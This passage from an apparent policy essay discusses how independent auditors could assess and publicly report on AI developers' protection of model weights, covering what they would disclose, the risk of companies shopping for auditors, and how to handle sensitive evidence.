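| Reports of attack tests | The attackers' starting point, the time they had and whether they succeeded |
| Exceptions to the security controls | How many there are, and whether any leads to the weights |
| The company's estimate of the chance of theft | An upper limit |
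| Redacted passages | Whether they would change the conclusion |
| Records of which tier each model received | The tier, and whether the required mitigations were in place |

Almost nothing in the right-hand column would help an attacker, though the auditor might have to wait to disclose a successful attack until the company had fixed the weakness.

The public would still have to trust the auditor. If the developer chooses the auditor and can suppress the result, it can keep hiring auditors until one approves. Suppose each of three auditors has a 20% chance of wrongly passing a company with poor security. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one passes it, and the company can publish only that report. Announcing each audit before it begins makes this much harder, because people will ask about the unpublished audits.

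The findings also need enough context for readers to judge them. Readers can learn little from a finding that "the security was adequate" unless the auditor states which attackers it considered and what it could not examine. METR did this well in its review. It listed the claims it assessed, graded how serious each problem was and stated which evidence it had seen only in summary. Even readers who had never seen the survey could understand from the review why its reassuring answers proved so little.

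Security teams may reasonably object that a thief could steal sensitive details from any auditor who holds them. A company can reduce this risk by having auditors read the most sensitive records on its premises and take no copies. It would then need to keep those records unchanged so that a regulator or a second auditor could later check the same evidence.
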